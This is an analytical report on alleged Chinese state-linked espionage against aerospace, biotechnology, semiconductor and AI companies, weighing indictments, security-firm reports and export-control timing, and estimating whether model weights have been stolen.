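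The 2021 indictment of hackers from the group APT40 is more specific about technology. Prosecutors accused three officers of the MSS's Hainan department of running a front company, Hainan Xiandun, whose hackers broke into companies, universities and government bodies in a dozen countries between 2011 and 2018. The fourth defendant, Wu Shurong, allegedly wrote malware and supervised other hackers. Prosecutors charged the four with computer fraud and with conspiring to commit economic espionage, which requires proof of an intended benefit to the Chinese state.

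The files the hackers allegedly sought included technology for submersibles and self-driving vehicles, chemical formulas, information about servicing commercial aircraft, and genetic-sequencing technology and data. They also looked for information that would help Chinese state companies win contracts abroad, for example to build high-speed railways. Several of these subjects fit China's industrial plans, but the railway information fits only loosely because it would have helped China sell a technology it already had.

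The hackers targeted universities and research institutes for their work on infectious diseases, including Ebola, MERS, HIV, Marburg and tularaemia. China's 2006 plan included a special project on major infectious diseases, and HIV was one of its main concerns. But Ebola and Marburg were not common in China, and armies study both, along with tularaemia, as possible biological weapons. The research could have served public health, a drug company or military defence, and the charges do not establish which.

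Universities allegedly helped mostly with recruitment and administration, so their help does not settle the question either. No court has tested the allegations, because the defendants have not faced trial.

### COVID-19 research

In July 2020, the United States charged Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi, hackers who had allegedly spent a decade stealing from companies, sometimes for their own profit and sometimes for the MSS's Guangdong department. Their earlier victims made products ranging from medical devices to video games. Prosecutors alleged that in 2020, after the pandemic began, the two looked for weaknesses in the networks of companies working on COVID-19 vaccines, treatments and tests. The indictment did not allege that they obtained any of this research.

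In the case against Xu Zewei and Zhang Yu, prosecutors allege that Xu, the Shanghai Powerock employee arrested in Italy, hacked American universities and researchers under the direction of the MSS's Shanghai bureau. According to the Justice Department, he told one of the bureau's officers on 19 February 2020 that he had broken into the network of a research university in southern Texas. The department alleges that three days later the officer told him to get into the email accounts of particular virologists and immunologists there who were working on COVID-19, and that Xu later confirmed he had copied their contents.

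If prosecutors can prove this, they will have shown that an intelligence officer chose a subject and the researchers who studied it, then received a report that the hacker had done the job. The Jiangsu messages show similar supervision, but the order to plant malware at Safran did not specify which technical files to take. The Shanghai messages do not show who had asked the officer for the research.

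The hackers broke into at least two universities in the Houston area, according to Government Technology. A grand jury charged both men in 2023, but the public learned of the indictment only after Xu's arrest in July 2025, more than five years after the first intrusions. Italy extradited him in April 2026, and he appeared in federal court in Houston on nine counts, according to KRIS-TV's *Chinese national extradited to the US to face charges*. Zhang was still at large, Columbia Gorge News reported that month. Neither man had yet been tried on the charges.

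The later part of the same indictment concerns HAFNIUM, a campaign in early 2021 that exploited flaws in Microsoft's email servers and compromised thousands of computers worldwide. The victims included a law firm, where Xu and others allegedly searched the mail for information about American policymakers and for terms such as "Chinese sources" and "MSS". Xu, a contractor, had apparently moved from targeting medical research to collecting political and security intelligence within about a year. This makes it hard to describe him, or the bureau directing him, as a specialist in any one industrial priority.

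The targeting of COVID-19 research is poor evidence that hacking follows industrial plans. No plan had anticipated the disease, and every government wanted a vaccine and better information about it. In July 2020 Britain, the United States and Canada accused Russian intelligence of hacking vaccine researchers too, although Russia had no equivalent of Made in China 2025. The February messages also came so early that the Shanghai officer may have been as interested in what foreign scientists were learning about the virus, which had first appeared in Wuhan, as in how to make a product.

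Biotechnology had also been in the plans for so long that almost any theft of medical research in 2020 would have matched one of them. A better test would be whether Chinese hackers kept looking for vaccine technology after the emergency, particularly methods that Chinese companies still lacked.

If the allegations are true, the case shows that the Shanghai bureau could quickly meet a new need by redirecting a company that already worked for it, without waiting for a new industrial plan or setting up a new hacking unit. It could use the same arrangement to respond to an export ban or a sudden component shortage, so the news may be a better guide to next month's targets than a long-term plan.

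### How the two fields compare

The aerospace cases are stronger evidence of deliberate targeting than the biotechnology cases. The Jiangsu hackers allegedly attacked an engine maker and several of its suppliers over five years, and Xu Yanjun later pursued one part of an engine. That pattern is hard to explain by chance. The biotechnology cases range from Ebola to gene sequencing, and the most narrowly targeted one followed a global emergency.

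The record of what the hackers took is incomplete in both fields. Prosecutors allege that hackers copied confidential files from two engine suppliers, but have not publicly described the files. Xu Yanjun's conviction in the GE case was for attempting to steal trade secrets. In the Houston case, prosecutors can identify the mailboxes, but a scientist's email may contain anything from unpublished results to routine messages.

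A jury has found that an MSS officer conspired to steal aviation secrets. The alleged instruction about COVID-19 researchers is clearer about who gave the orders, but it is unproved. Both cases can be traced to a provincial-level bureau, but neither shows whether the original request came from a company, a ministry in Beijing or the bureau itself.

The aerospace hacking also had an obvious potential beneficiary, since Chinese state companies were developing a rival to the targeted engine. The COVID-19 charges name no Chinese company or laboratory that received the stolen research. China's first widely used vaccines relied on inactivated virus, a long-established method, and its regulators did not authorise a domestic mRNA vaccine until March 2023, more than two years after Western countries began using theirs.

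## Semiconductor firms and the effect of export controls

Chips provide a clearer test than engines or medicines of whether losing a supplier drives espionage. Only a few companies can carry out the hardest steps in making chips, and since October 2022 the United States and its allies have cut off China's supply of particular products on known dates. If these cutoffs drove espionage, hackers should have turned towards the makers of those products soon afterwards.

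### What China can no longer buy

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips. The equipment rules applied to Chinese factories producing any of the following:

- logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer
- DRAM, the main working memory of computers, with a half-pitch (half the distance between repeated features) of 18 nanometres or less
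- flash storage chips with at least 128 layers

Japan restricted exports of 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands began requiring licences for more of its lithography machines that September. The United States tightened its rules in October 2023 and extended them in December 2024 to high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep an AI processor busy.

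China depended on a handful of foreign companies for advanced chip technology. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sold most of the software for designing advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML was the only commercial maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, and it had never delivered one to China. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron made nearly all high-bandwidth memory. Chinese factories also lacked the best process recipes, the settings for the hundreds of steps that turn a silicon wafer into chips. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, develops these recipes through years of trial and error.

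An increase in thefts from equipment makers would be better evidence of the export controls' effect than an increase in thefts from chip factories. A ban gives Chinese engineers a new reason to want the drawings of a machine they cannot buy. But TSMC never sold its manufacturing recipes to competitors, so thieves had much the same reason to want them before the 2022 controls. A recipe may even lose value after a ban if it only works on a machine that Chinese factories cannot import.

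### Chimera in Taiwan and at NXP

The best-documented hacking of chip companies happened before these controls. *Chimera APT Threat Report*, by the Taiwanese security firm CyCraft, describes a group that attacked companies at the Hsinchu science park, the centre of Taiwan's chip industry, in 2018 and 2019. The hackers targeted at least seven companies, according to Lyngaas (2020). C.K. Chen, a CyCraft researcher, said they attacked the leading company in a market segment, then its subsidiaries, competitors, partners and suppliers.

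CyCraft examined more than 30,000 computers and described two of the victims in detail, without naming them. At one, the intruders logged in to the remote-access server with a valid password, which CyCraft thinks they got from an earlier data breach. They disguised their main tool as Google's software updater and controlled it through servers on Google's cloud, which made the traffic hard to recognise. They then altered the program that checks employees' passwords so that one master password opened any account. Employees' own passwords still worked, so they had no reason to notice the change.

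CyCraft was already monitoring that company and found malicious activity on only two days, 9 and 10 December 2019. The other victim noticed something odd during a network upgrade and called in CyCraft in November 2019. By then the hackers had been inside its network for 13 months and had compromised 24 computers. Without the upgrade, this intrusion might never have been counted.

CyCraft inferred what the hackers had taken there from file names, which mentioned a product roadmap, chip settings and kits for writing software to run on the chips. A competitor would value the roadmap, but the list also included an installation guide, which chip companies routinely give to customers. None of the file names CyCraft published refers to a manufacturing recipe.

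CyCraft suspected that the group was based in China because its methods resembled those in earlier attacks, and thought that a competitor or a country might be behind it. Dutch reporting later tied the name Chimera to China more firmly. The newspaper NRC reported in November 2023 that the group had spent more than two years inside NXP, a large Dutch chip company. According to van Gerven, in *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP's network for two years*, the hackers had access from late 2017 to early 2020 and took large amounts of sensitive data, but it is unclear which designs or software this included.

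The hackers first got into NXP's network with login details from earlier leaks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese hackers steal chip designs from major Dutch semiconductor company*. They then returned every few weeks to collect more, Techzine reports. NXP admitted that they had taken intellectual property but said it had suffered no material damage. The security firm Fox-IT discovered the intrusion partly by luck, when it noticed connections from NXP's network while investigating a break-in at the Dutch airline Transavia.

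Export controls cannot explain the start of this campaign. The hackers entered NXP almost five years before the October 2022 rules, and several months before the United States cut off ZTE in April 2018. NXP is also best known for its car and bank card chips, and China could buy these. The theft fits the general ambition of Made in China 2025 better than it fits the need to replace a lost supplier. The same group also obtained Transavia's passenger records, a more traditional intelligence target because they show who is travelling where.

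NXP had disclosed a breach in its annual reports, but the details became public 13 months after the American export controls began. A count of thefts based on the dates of news coverage would therefore wrongly place this one after the controls.

### The phishing campaigns of 2025

The most direct evidence of growing interest in chips comes from *Phish and Chips*, a July 2025 report by the American email security company Proofpoint. Phishing means sending deceptive messages to get people to open a malicious file or give away their passwords. Proofpoint had seen only "sporadic" Chinese targeting of the chip industry in recent years, but from March 2025 it saw several phishing campaigns by different groups, mostly against Taiwanese organisations.

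| Group | Dates | Recipients | Lure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNK_ColtCentury | October 2024 | Legal staff at a Taiwanese chip organisation | A harmless message to start a conversation |
| UNK_SparkyCarp | November 2024 and March 2025 | A Taiwanese chip company | A false warning about account security (March) |
| UNK_DropPitch | April and May 2025 | Investment analysts who follow Taiwanese chip companies | An offer of collaboration from a fictitious investment firm |
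| UNK_FistBump | May and June 2025 | Recruitment staff at chip manufacturers, packagers, testers and suppliers | A job application from a graduate student |

Mark Kelly, a researcher at Proofpoint, told Reuters that the hackers had targeted about 15 to 20 organisations. Proofpoint had never before seen hackers target some of these organisations, according to Tech Wire Asia (2025).

UNK_FistBump's messages were fairly convincing. The group sent them from Taiwanese university accounts that were probably hijacked, with subject lines naming jobs such as "bumping engineer". Bumping adds tiny solder connections to a chip and matters in advanced packaging, including memory stacking. But the hackers may have chosen the title because recruiters would expect such applications, so it is not good evidence of what they wanted to steal.

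Nobody has shown publicly that the campaigns led to a theft. Proofpoint told CSO that it knew of no company the hackers had compromised. However, its researchers watched UNK_DropPitch use malware to explore computers and install remote-control software on those that seemed interesting. Someone must have run the malicious files on these computers, though researchers could have set the computers up as bait. The hackers' commands contained typing errors, which suggests that a person typed them.

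The choice of recipients also doesn't establish the purpose. An investment analyst is unlikely to have TSMC's process recipes but may know about orders, factory capacity and which customers are in trouble. That information could help a Chinese chipmaker plan its production, or help an official judge how much damage the export controls were doing. In June 2025 UNK_DropPitch turned to American universities and think tanks, so it was not only interested in chips.

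A contractor may have carried out at least some of the activity. *Tall Tales* (2026), a study of fake journalists by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found activity and infrastructure that Proofpoint had also documented. Citizen Lab thinks the hackers probably only break into email accounts, perhaps under a specific contract, while other groups carry out further surveillance. If so, their victims would reflect what several customers wanted, and one new order could cause an increase in attacks on chip companies.

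UNK_FistBump used a malicious program that Proofpoint had previously seen only APT41 use. APT41 is the group whose targets FireEye had compared with China's five-year plans, and it had also attacked Taiwanese chip companies from hijacked university accounts. Proofpoint still treats the two groups as separate because other parts of their methods differ and Chinese groups often share tools.

### Technology taken by employees

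The most important court case about Chinese chip espionage depended on insiders rather than hacking. Fujian Jinhua was a state-owned company founded in 2016 to make DRAM, which no Chinese company then produced at scale. It hired UMC, a Taiwanese chip manufacturer, to develop the technology. UMC put the project under Stephen Chen, who had run the Taiwanese subsidiary of the American memory maker Micron. American prosecutors alleged that Chen recruited two Micron engineers and that one of them took more than 900 files.

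In October 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying Jinhua without a licence. Days later, the Justice Department announced charges against Jinhua, UMC and three men, including conspiracy to commit economic espionage. Jinhua could not finish its production line without American equipment, so the export ban stopped the project long before any court ruled on the theft.

UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in October 2020 and agreed to pay $60 million. Prosecutors dropped the economic espionage charge against it. Jinhua went to trial before Judge Maxine Chesney, without a jury. She acquitted the company in February 2024 because prosecutors had not proved that it had misappropriated Micron's secrets. Micron and Jinhua had settled their own dispute two months earlier.

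It was much clearer in this case than in the Chimera attacks what technology was stolen, who took it and who was likely to benefit. A Chinese state company needed DRAM technology, and its partner admitted to a crime involving a competitor's DRAM secrets. Even so, prosecutors could not convince a judge that the Chinese company was guilty. This is a reason not to infer that a Chinese company ordered or knew of a theft just because it stood to gain.

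Recent cases have been similar. In December 2025 South Korean prosecutors charged ten people over the alleged transfer of Samsung's DRAM technology to CXMT, a Chinese memory maker. They said one of the accused had copied hundreds of manufacturing steps into a notebook by hand, which would leave no trace for a security firm to find. In July 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors indicted four former TSMC employees for allegedly stealing confidential technology to transfer to China (Chen, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*). An employee also took Google's AI chip designs.

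Hiring is another, often legal, way to get this knowledge. Feng and Tatlow (2026), in *China's other semiconductor "spy" story*, describe how the United Front, the Communist Party's organisation for building influence outside the party, looks for ethnic Chinese chip experts around the world, particularly in Taiwan. They draw on documents from Jinan University in Guangzhou, which has a data centre for "overseas Chinese affairs". Taiwan restricts Chinese ownership of technology businesses. It has opened 166 investigations into such businesses since 2020 and won at least 36 convictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan cracks down on tech businesses with illegal Chinese ownership*.

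Process recipes involve a lot of the tacit knowledge that Gilli and Gilli describe, so an employee who has run a production step can be more useful than a stolen file. Even a complete count of intrusions will therefore leave out much of the espionage against chip companies.

### Did the controls increase hacking?

Several intelligence services and security firms think that blocking legal access to technology encourages espionage. The Dutch civilian intelligence service, the AIVD (2026), wrote that the more the Netherlands and the EU protect sensitive technology from legal but unwanted acquisition, the more foreign states turn to covert methods. The AIVD, the Dutch military intelligence service (MIVD) and the national security coordinator (NCTV) made a similar judgment about sanctions in *Dreigingsbeeld Statelijke Actoren 2025* (2025). Proofpoint was more cautious, writing that export controls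 had "likely reinforced" the priority of collecting information about chips.

The reasoning is plausible, because a stolen design becomes worth more to a Chinese company that can no longer buy the foreign product. The Dutch services can also draw on secret intelligence about particular attempts. But they were describing foreign states in general and did not publish figures showing that Chinese hacking of chip companies had increased.

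The timing gives this explanation only weak support. The campaigns Proofpoint reported began in March 2025, 29 months after the first broad controls. The US restriction on high-bandwidth memory, three months before the campaigns, looks like a better match, but two of the groups had already approached Taiwanese chip organisations in October and November 2024. The hackers could have been preparing for a restriction that newspapers were predicting, but if preparation counts as a response to the controls, almost any date would fit the explanation.

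Governments have also introduced so many controls that a campaign is likely to start soon after one of them by chance. The five measures described above came in October 2022, July 2023, September 2023, October 2023 and December 2024. Suppose an analyst counts a campaign as a possible response if it starts in the same month as a measure or in the next five months. Those periods overlap, but together they cover 21 of the 33 months from October 2022 to June 2025. A campaign that started in a random month would therefore have a 64% chance of being counted as a possible response.

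A better test needs a comparison group. An analyst could compare companies that make banned products with chip companies whose products China can still buy, before and after a ban. Writing *B* for the number of intrusions at the first group and *C* for the number at the second, the estimated effect is:

(*B* after − *B* before) − (*C* after − *C* before)

The subtraction removes any increase that affected both groups, provided they would otherwise have followed the same trend. If the two groups start with very different numbers of intrusions, the analyst should compare percentage growth instead. Nobody has published the counts needed for this calculation.

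General growth in Chinese hacking can look like a response to the export controls. CrowdStrike's figures imply that it saw about three and a half times as much China-linked activity in 2025 as in 2023. If a security firm had recorded 10 intrusions at chip companies in 2023 and 40 in 2025, growth at that general rate would have brought the count to 35, and only five intrusions would need another explanation.

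Taiwan's figures have the same problem. Its National Security Bureau counted an average of 1.23 million Chinese intrusion attempts a day against critical infrastructure in 2023, 2.46 million in 2024 and 2.63 million in 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The count covers nine sectors, including science parks, where many chip companies are based. However, CyberScoop's *Taiwan blames Chinese 'cyber army'* reports that the largest increases in 2025 were in energy and hospitals. The total also doubled in 2024 but grew by only 6% in 2025, when Proofpoint saw a sharp rise in phishing against chip companies. At these volumes most of the attempts are presumably automated probes, so the totals are a poor measure of careful attacks on a few companies.

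CrowdStrike reported in June 2026 that China-linked hackers had been the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the previous year, according to TechNews' *美研調：AI 熱潮下，科技業最大資安威脅來自中國相關駭客* (2026). That ranking does not show whether attacks on chip companies grew after the export controls.

Chip secrets are valuable enough to attract thieves even without export bans. In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people over TSMC's newest manufacturing process, alleging that a former TSMC engineer wanted the information to help his new employer, the Japanese equipment maker Tokyo Electron, win TSMC's business. Japan is an ally, and its companies faced no such ban. Another case is consistent with the idea that bans encourage theft. The three Dutch agencies describe a Russian engineer on trial over the alleged theft of chip documents from ASML and their transfer to Russia, which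 was also under sanctions.

Investigators may also have looked harder for attacks on the chip industry. Governments began treating chips as a security issue, which gave security firms more reason to study these attacks and publish what they found. Taiwan created a new offence of economic espionage involving core technologies only in 2022, so the first prosecution under that law, in 2026, does not mean the behaviour was new. The Dutch agencies acknowledge that they may be detecting more foreign activity partly because they are putting more effort into finding it.

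Proofpoint's figures are also limited because it mostly sees email. It reports that many established Chinese groups have moved from phishing to breaking in through edge devices (the routers and firewalls that connect an organisation to the internet), while new groups have taken up phishing. Proofpoint could therefore have missed many intrusions at chip companies before 2025 and then recorded an increase in phishing, the method it sees best. Still, several groups sent tailored messages to the same narrow industry within four months. This is hard to explain by investigators' attention alone, so phishing against Taiwanese chip companies probably did increase in the spring of 2025.

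Edge devices will make intrusions harder to count in future. Dutch intelligence services expect Chinese espionage through these devices to grow sharply, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch intelligence services AIVD and MIVD warn of growing Chinese cyberattacks* (2026). The MIVD estimates that the Netherlands probably detects only a limited share of Chinese operations against its interests, and NCTV's *Cybersecuritybeeld Nederland 2026* (2026) repeats the judgment. If a country detects 20% of intrusions one year and 30% the next, its count will rise by half even if the number of intrusions stays the same.

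Espionage can also lead to export controls. Washington banned exports to Jinhua because it believed the company was using stolen American technology. A simple comparison of dates would show espionage and export controls close together whichever came first.

Even if the controls did encourage covert acquisition, hacking may not have been its main form. The AIVD says its investigations in 2025 uncovered disguised investments and evasion of export restrictions as well as espionage. A Chinese factory that needs a banned machine can try to smuggle one in through another country or hire an engineer who used to maintain such machines, and either may be more useful than stolen drawings.

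## Intrusions aimed at AI companies

Model weights are probably the most valuable thing a thief could take from an AI company. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), drawing on earlier work by Nevo and colleagues, points out that weights combine the results of everything that makes training expensive, including the computing power, the collected and cleaned data, and the improvements to the training process. Models whose weights are kept private cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts. A thief could also remove the safeguards that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests.

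An AI company's knowledge of how to train models may be almost as valuable as the model weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends separate protection for training methods, model designs and test results, because these could be strategically valuable even to someone without the weights. AI companies also have much of what hackers look for in any technology company.

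| Target | What a thief could do with it | What else the thief would need |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model and remove its safeguards | Enough suitable chips |
| Training methods and test results | Train better models and avoid failed experiments | Experienced researchers, data and computing power |
| Source code | Copy software for training or running models, or look for security flaws | Engineers who can adapt it |
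| Training data | Train or improve another model | Computing power |
| Designs for chips and clusters (large groups of chips wired together) | Build better AI hardware | A chip factory and other suppliers |
| Staff email | Learn about plans, contracts and disputes | Analysts who can find the useful messages |
| Access to customers | Read their confidential data or enter their networks | A connection from the company's systems to theirs |

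An intelligence service would want staff email and customer access at almost any large company, so an intrusion aimed at them is weak evidence about industrial policy. Even model weights have uses outside industry. US officials cited by Mehta (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* say that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, have built software that can break some of the encryption protecting banks, communications and national security information. An intelligence service would want such software even if no five-year plan mentioned AI.

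### The phishing of OpenAI's staff

The best-documented attempt on an AI developer took place in May 2024. Hackers emailed fewer than ten people, all of whom seemed directly connected to one leading American AI organisation, according to Proofpoint's *Security Brief*. The sender posed as a user who was having trouble with an AI tool and asked for help from "technical personnel". An attached file would have installed SugarGh0st, a program that gives an outsider control of a computer. Axios's *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* noted that phishing campaigns are rarely this narrow.

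Proofpoint did not name the organisation, but OpenAI announced in October 2024 that the same group had targeted its employees. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) gives the same month for the attack and the same name for the attached file as Proofpoint did, so the two companies were almost certainly describing one campaign.

The evidence that the hackers worked for China is limited. Researchers found traces of Chinese in the group's files, and SugarGh0st is a modified version of an older program that Chinese-speaking hackers typically use. Proofpoint had no other evidence to support the attribution, and OpenAI referred to a "suspected China-based adversary".

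Proofpoint thought the hackers probably wanted unpublished information about generative AI. It based this on the recipients, the subject of the emails and the request for technical staff, but said it could not confidently connect the campaign to a specific state objective. The recipients are the best evidence of the three, because a complaint about ChatGPT is a natural email to send anyone at OpenAI, whatever the hackers are looking for.

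Proofpoint also pointed to a possible motive. On 8 May 2024 Reuters reported that the US government was working on further limits to Chinese access to generative AI, and Proofpoint suggested that hackers might target people with access to technology that China could no longer get. But Proofpoint's list of technical evidence shows that it first saw the malicious file the same day. The hackers must have prepared the file earlier, so the news report did not prompt the campaign, although they may have expected such restrictions.

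There is no public evidence that the hackers took anything. OpenAI contacted the employees it believed were targeted, and said the attempts had failed because its security systems stopped the emails before they reached any work account. However, the hackers had also written to personal accounts, which a company's mail filters do not protect, and OpenAI did not separately explain what happened to those messages.

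The group had many other targets. The earlier known ones were mostly political organisations in the Middle East, Africa and Asia, and Proofpoint had seen it go after an American telecoms company, an international media organisation and a South Asian government body. It was phishing governments at the same time as OpenAI's staff. OpenAI found ChatGPT accounts that shared the hackers' infrastructure. The users of those accounts had asked about weaknesses in a well-known carmaker's systems and about topics that would interest government employees.

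OpenAI believed that nobody had publicly identified an American AI company as a target of this group before. That is consistent with a growing interest in AI, but the group had only emerged in 2023, so there was little earlier activity for comparison.

### Targets that only sound like AI companies

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to help attack about 30 organisations around the world. The targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and the hackers got into a small number of them. Anthropic did not report a break-in at its own network.

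Anthropic did not name the targets. Some large technology companies develop AI models, so the hackers could have been looking for AI technology at one or more of them. But the list of target categories is as broad as those in many earlier Chinese campaigns, and it does not list AI developers separately.

A headline can also be wrong about whether the targets were AI companies. In October 2026 Greig covered Chinese phishing under a headline about "AI firms", but the AI experts who received the emails worked at universities, think tanks and law firms.

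### What CrowdStrike counted

In June 2026, CrowdStrike's *2026 Technology Threat Landscape Report* attributed more than 58% of state-sponsored "targeted intrusions" at technology companies to China-linked groups. The figure covers the year from 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2026.

In its summary, CrowdStrike reasoned that AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target" because China wants to be self-sufficient and competitive in important new technologies. But CrowdStrike presented the theft as fact in the headline of its press release, "China Steals AI Capabilities It Can't Build". Neither document describes a case in which Chinese hackers took model weights, training code or any other AI technology.

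CrowdStrike's full findings named no targeted companies, according to *Chinese Hackers Pose Biggest Espionage Threat to Tech Firms, CrowdStrike Says* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by Claims Journal. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told Reuters that the threat extended to the major AI laboratories and to smaller developers of specialised models. Meyers may know of cases that customers have asked the company to keep secret, but outsiders cannot check them.

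The press release also makes one campaign sound more successful than the summary does. According to the summary, a group called Murky Panda tried a few common passwords on many accounts at more than 340 mostly American organisations "across sectors". In the release, the same campaign "impacted" more than 340 organisations and appears under a heading about stealing technology for Beijing's AI ambitions. Two months later, the Justice Department also blurred the difference between trying to get into an account and succeeding in its QTFY announcement.

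CrowdStrike's definition of technology is also wide, covering hardware, software and semiconductor companies as well as IT services and consulting firms. CrowdStrike found China-linked groups seeking access to customers' networks through technology companies, as APT10 had done. One of the groups concentrated on email systems in East and Southeast Asia that might give it access to government communications. Intrusions into technology companies count towards the 58% even if the hackers had no interest in the companies themselves.

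### Why China's 58% and North Korea's 47% do not conflict

CrowdStrike attributed 47% of state-sponsored activity against technology companies to a North Korean group, Famous Chollima. The two figures add up to 105%, so they cannot be shares of the same total.

The 47% is a share of all state-sponsored "hands-on-keyboard" operations, in which a person types commands inside the victim's network instead of relying on automated malware. The 58% excludes Famous Chollima. According to TechInformed, CrowdStrike left the group out because it was so active that it would have distorted the comparison. But on its podcast page, CrowdStrike (2026) called the 58% a share of "interactive" intrusions, another name for hands-on-keyboard operations, so a reader could easily think the two percentages were directly comparable.

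If both figures do count the same type of event, we can work out what happens when Famous Chollima is back in the total. The other groups then share the remaining 53%, so China's share is 58.5% × 0.53, or about 31%. North Korea has the 47% plus its other groups' share of the rest:

| Country linked to the hackers | Share without Famous Chollima | Estimated share with it |
|---|---|---|
| China | 58.5% | 31.0% |
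| North Korea | 22.0% | 58.7% |
| Iran | 14.6% | 7.7% |
| Russia | 4.9% | 2.6% |

CrowdStrike had a good reason to exclude the group. Its members use false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies, mainly to earn money for the North Korean government, so including them in a count of espionage would understate the share of hackers who are after information. China was probably the largest source of those hackers. But criminals carried out 65% of all hands-on-keyboard operations against the sector, so the 58% does not mean that most hacking of technology companies is Chinese. If states were responsible for the other 35%, China-linked groups carried out about 11% of the total (0.31 × 0.35).

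### Why one year's share cannot show a trend

China-linked groups' share of intrusions can rise while the number they carry out falls. For example, if they had carried out 30 of 60 intrusions one year and 24 of 41 the next, their share would have risen from 50% to 58.5%. To show a move towards technology, CrowdStrike would have to publish the number of China-linked intrusions at technology companies and in other sectors over several years, using the same definitions.

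The 24 and 41 in this example are also the smallest whole numbers that fit CrowdStrike's published breakdown, with nine intrusions for North Korea, six for Iran and two for Russia. The real total may be larger. If it was 41, there were too few intrusions to distinguish a 58.5% share from the previous year's 50%, because the difference would be less than one standard deviation.

CrowdStrike describes technology as the industry most targeted by criminals and states combined "for the past several years", so technology's first place in the latest ranking is not a sign of a recent change. The ranking also does not separate AI developers from other technology companies, so it would not show a shift by Chinese hackers from software companies to AI laboratories, or in the other direction.

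### Known thefts at AI companies and their suppliers

Hackers have stolen information from AI companies, but none of the known thefts has been publicly linked to China. In early 2023, a hacker broke into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work and took details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker apparently did not get training data or algorithms, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024).

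A series of attacks in 2026 went through software and suppliers that many AI companies share. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* that one victim was Mercor, a startup that provides training data and works with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Tom's Hardware, a criminal group called Lapsus$ allegedly took about four terabytes of data after other hackers had compromised an open-source tool that Mercor used. The thieves auctioned the data, which CAIS, an American AI safety organisation, thought might be worth billions of dollars. CAIS also noted that Google had traced one of the largest attacks in the series to North Korea.

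A group called TeamPCP stole 450 repositories of source code and training data from the French developer Mistral, according to the OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). The group threatened to publish the files if nobody bought them. Mistral confirmed a breach but said its core systems and users' data were unaffected. OpenAI also confirmed that hackers had reached two employees' devices and stolen a limited number of internal credentials, according to Memeburn's *OpenAI code security issue* (2026).

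These cases show that many kinds of thieves target AI companies. They do not confirm the industrial-plan view's prediction that Chinese hackers would shift to AI targets faster than other hackers, and the clearest state link among them is to North Korea.

The comparison is biased, however, because the victims of criminals are much more likely to become known. Criminals who want to sell stolen files or demand a ransom have to tell somebody what they have, whereas spies try to stay hidden. A Chinese company or intelligence service could also buy files from criminals without hacking anyone. There is no public evidence that this happened with the Mercor or Mistral data, but China-linked contractors already sell stolen material to several customers, so such a purchase would be a familiar kind of arrangement.

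### Has anyone stolen model weights?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case appears to have become public in the following year. Tom's Hardware reported that in 2026 outsiders gained unauthorised use of Mythos, an Anthropic model with restricted access, partly through information from the Mercor breach. Using a model on its developer's computers is different from having the weights, because the developer can cut off access and the user cannot retrain the model to remove its built-in safeguards.

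One explanation for the silence is that no state has stolen a leading model's weights. The files are very large, so copying them creates a lot of outgoing traffic that a company can watch for. Chinese developers also have easier ways to learn from American models. In September 2026, three US agencies warned that Chinese companies were distilling these models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Others have obtained technology from employees, as in the case of Google's AI chips. But distillation gives only an imperfect copy and does not work on a model that outsiders cannot use, so hackers would still have a reason to steal the weights of a developer's best unreleased model.

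The other explanation is that a theft has happened but remains secret or undetected. OpenAI told its employees and board about the forum breach in April 2023, but the public learned of it only from press reports in 2024. The NXP intrusion and the COVID-19 research case also took years to become public. With a similar delay, a theft of weights in 2025 could stay secret until 2027 or later.

Gekker and colleagues argue that publicly known attacks are "only a fraction" of the real number, particularly for targets as valuable as the leading AI systems. Several of them work for a company that sells security services to AI laboratories, so they have an interest in a high estimate, although independent reviewers checked the work for this bias. Their claim is plausible, but it covers attacks in general, and even a large number of hidden attempts could include no successful theft of model weights.

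The companies' defences do not rule out a theft either. RAND, an American research organisation, has defined five levels of security for model weights. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, told the Financial Times that Anthropic and OpenAI were "not even fully" at the third level, according to Mehta. She considered this far too weak to stop a country like China. Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that its security was insufficient against the most capable state hackers. Intruders skilled enough to steal the weights might also have avoided detection.

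OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its own staff (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there. It did not say which country they came from, and CrowdStrike associates that method mainly with North Korea.

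How much the silence should reassure anyone depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Suppose that, before considering the public record, someone thinks there is a probability *p* that a state has stolen the weights of a leading model, and a probability *d* that such a theft would be known by now. Since no theft is known, the probability becomes:

*p* × (1 − *d*) / [*p* × (1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

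If *p* is 20% and *d* is 90%, the result is about 2%, so the silence would be strong evidence that no theft has occurred. If *d* is 30%, the result is about 15%, only slightly lower than the starting estimate. The long delays in other cases suggest that the lower *d* is more realistic, at least for recent thefts.

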